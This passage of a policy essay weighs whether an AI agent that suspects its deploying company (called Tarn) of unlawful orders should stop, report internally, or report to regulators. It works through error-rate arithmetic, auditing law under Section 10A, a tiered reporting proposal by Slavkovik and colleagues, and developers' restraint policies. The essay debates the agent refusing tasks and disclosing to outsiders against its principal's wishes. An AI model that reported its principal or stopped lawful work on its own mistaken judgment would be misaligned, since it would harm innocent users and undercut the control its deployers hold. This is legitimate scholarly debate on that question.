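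The argument against this is that regulators would receive too many reports to investigate. In a million tasks, the agent with a 1 percent error rate on lawful tasks would correctly suspect 8,000 unlawful tasks and wrongly suspect 9,900 lawful ones. The SEC could investigate all 29 Section 10A reports it had received by May 2003, but a regulator that received 17,900 reports from one type of agent would have to ignore most of them.

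A mistaken report also does more damage than a mistaken stop. Suppose stopping costs Tarn $500 in delay, while an unlawful purchase would cost someone $50,000. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of illegality is above 1 percent. A report to a regulator might cost Tarn $25,000 in legal fees and lost business even if Tarn has done nothing wrong. If the report would prevent the same $50,000 loss, reporting is worthwhile only if that chance is above 50 percent. An agent that puts the chance at 45 percent should therefore stop but not report.

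Confidentiality is another objection. Slavkovik and colleagues discuss the example of a smart home that calls the police after detecting marijuana smoke from a teenager's room, and they favor very strong privacy protection at home. They also accept that attackers could exploit a reporting channel to extract a company's secrets.

The leading developers' written policies favor restraint, although the passages here cover an agent's goals in general, not reporting in particular. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue on their own. The models should instead follow a chain of command that puts OpenAI's rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Under the *Model Spec*, a model should default to inaction when two of the most basic rules conflict. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet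 fully behave as the document describes.

Anthropic's policy similarly forbids Claude to assist in certain extreme harms, such as an attack with biological weapons, but these prohibitions don't require it to stop others from carrying out such attacks. Anthropic admits that this has "unattractive implications in some cases" and accepts them because it wants Claude to be predictable. Refusing never violates the prohibitions, though Anthropic warns that too much caution has serious downsides.

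These policies make sense for an agent that is often wrong and can't easily check what it has been told. But a refusal may achieve nothing if the principal can start another agent, and an internal report doesn't help if its only reader gave the unlawful order.

Slavkovik and colleagues propose tiered reporting channels to try to reduce the risk of false reports. An agent would normally report to internal compliance first. It could go to an independent auditor or a regulator only if the matter was urgent or the internal report had failed. The allegation would have to be serious, consistent with reliable evidence and based on information the agent was allowed to see. Investigators would replace the agent's identity with a pseudonym and log every attempt to look up the real identity. Anything sent outside these rules would count as an unauthorized disclosure.

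This answers part of the objection about errors, because someone screens a report before acting on it. But Slavkovik and colleagues don't report a trial of the design. They also treat disclosures about an agent's user separately, as exceptions to confidentiality. Tarn both deploys its agent and benefits from its work, so it isn't obvious which rules would apply. The law is also unsettled. The EU protects people who report wrongdoing, but Slavkovik and colleagues question whether that protection covers someone who builds a machine to report it, and they ask who would be liable if the machine were wrong.

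Auditing law suggests a compromise that isn't in these proposals. Section 10A gives a company the chance to notify the SEC before its auditor does. Tarn could similarly agree in advance that the system will send the notice to an outside lawyer if Tarn's compliance officer doesn't record a decision within two business days. The lawyer, not the agent, would decide whether anyone else needed to know.

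Tarn would have authorized this route, so the agent wouldn't be acting against its principal's instructions. The lawyer could also discard most false alarms before they reached a regulator. But a company that planned to break the law would be unlikely to agree to this arrangement. Congress made Section 10A compulsory, and a rule for agents would probably have to be compulsory too, at least for work where an unlawful order could seriously hurt people outside the company.
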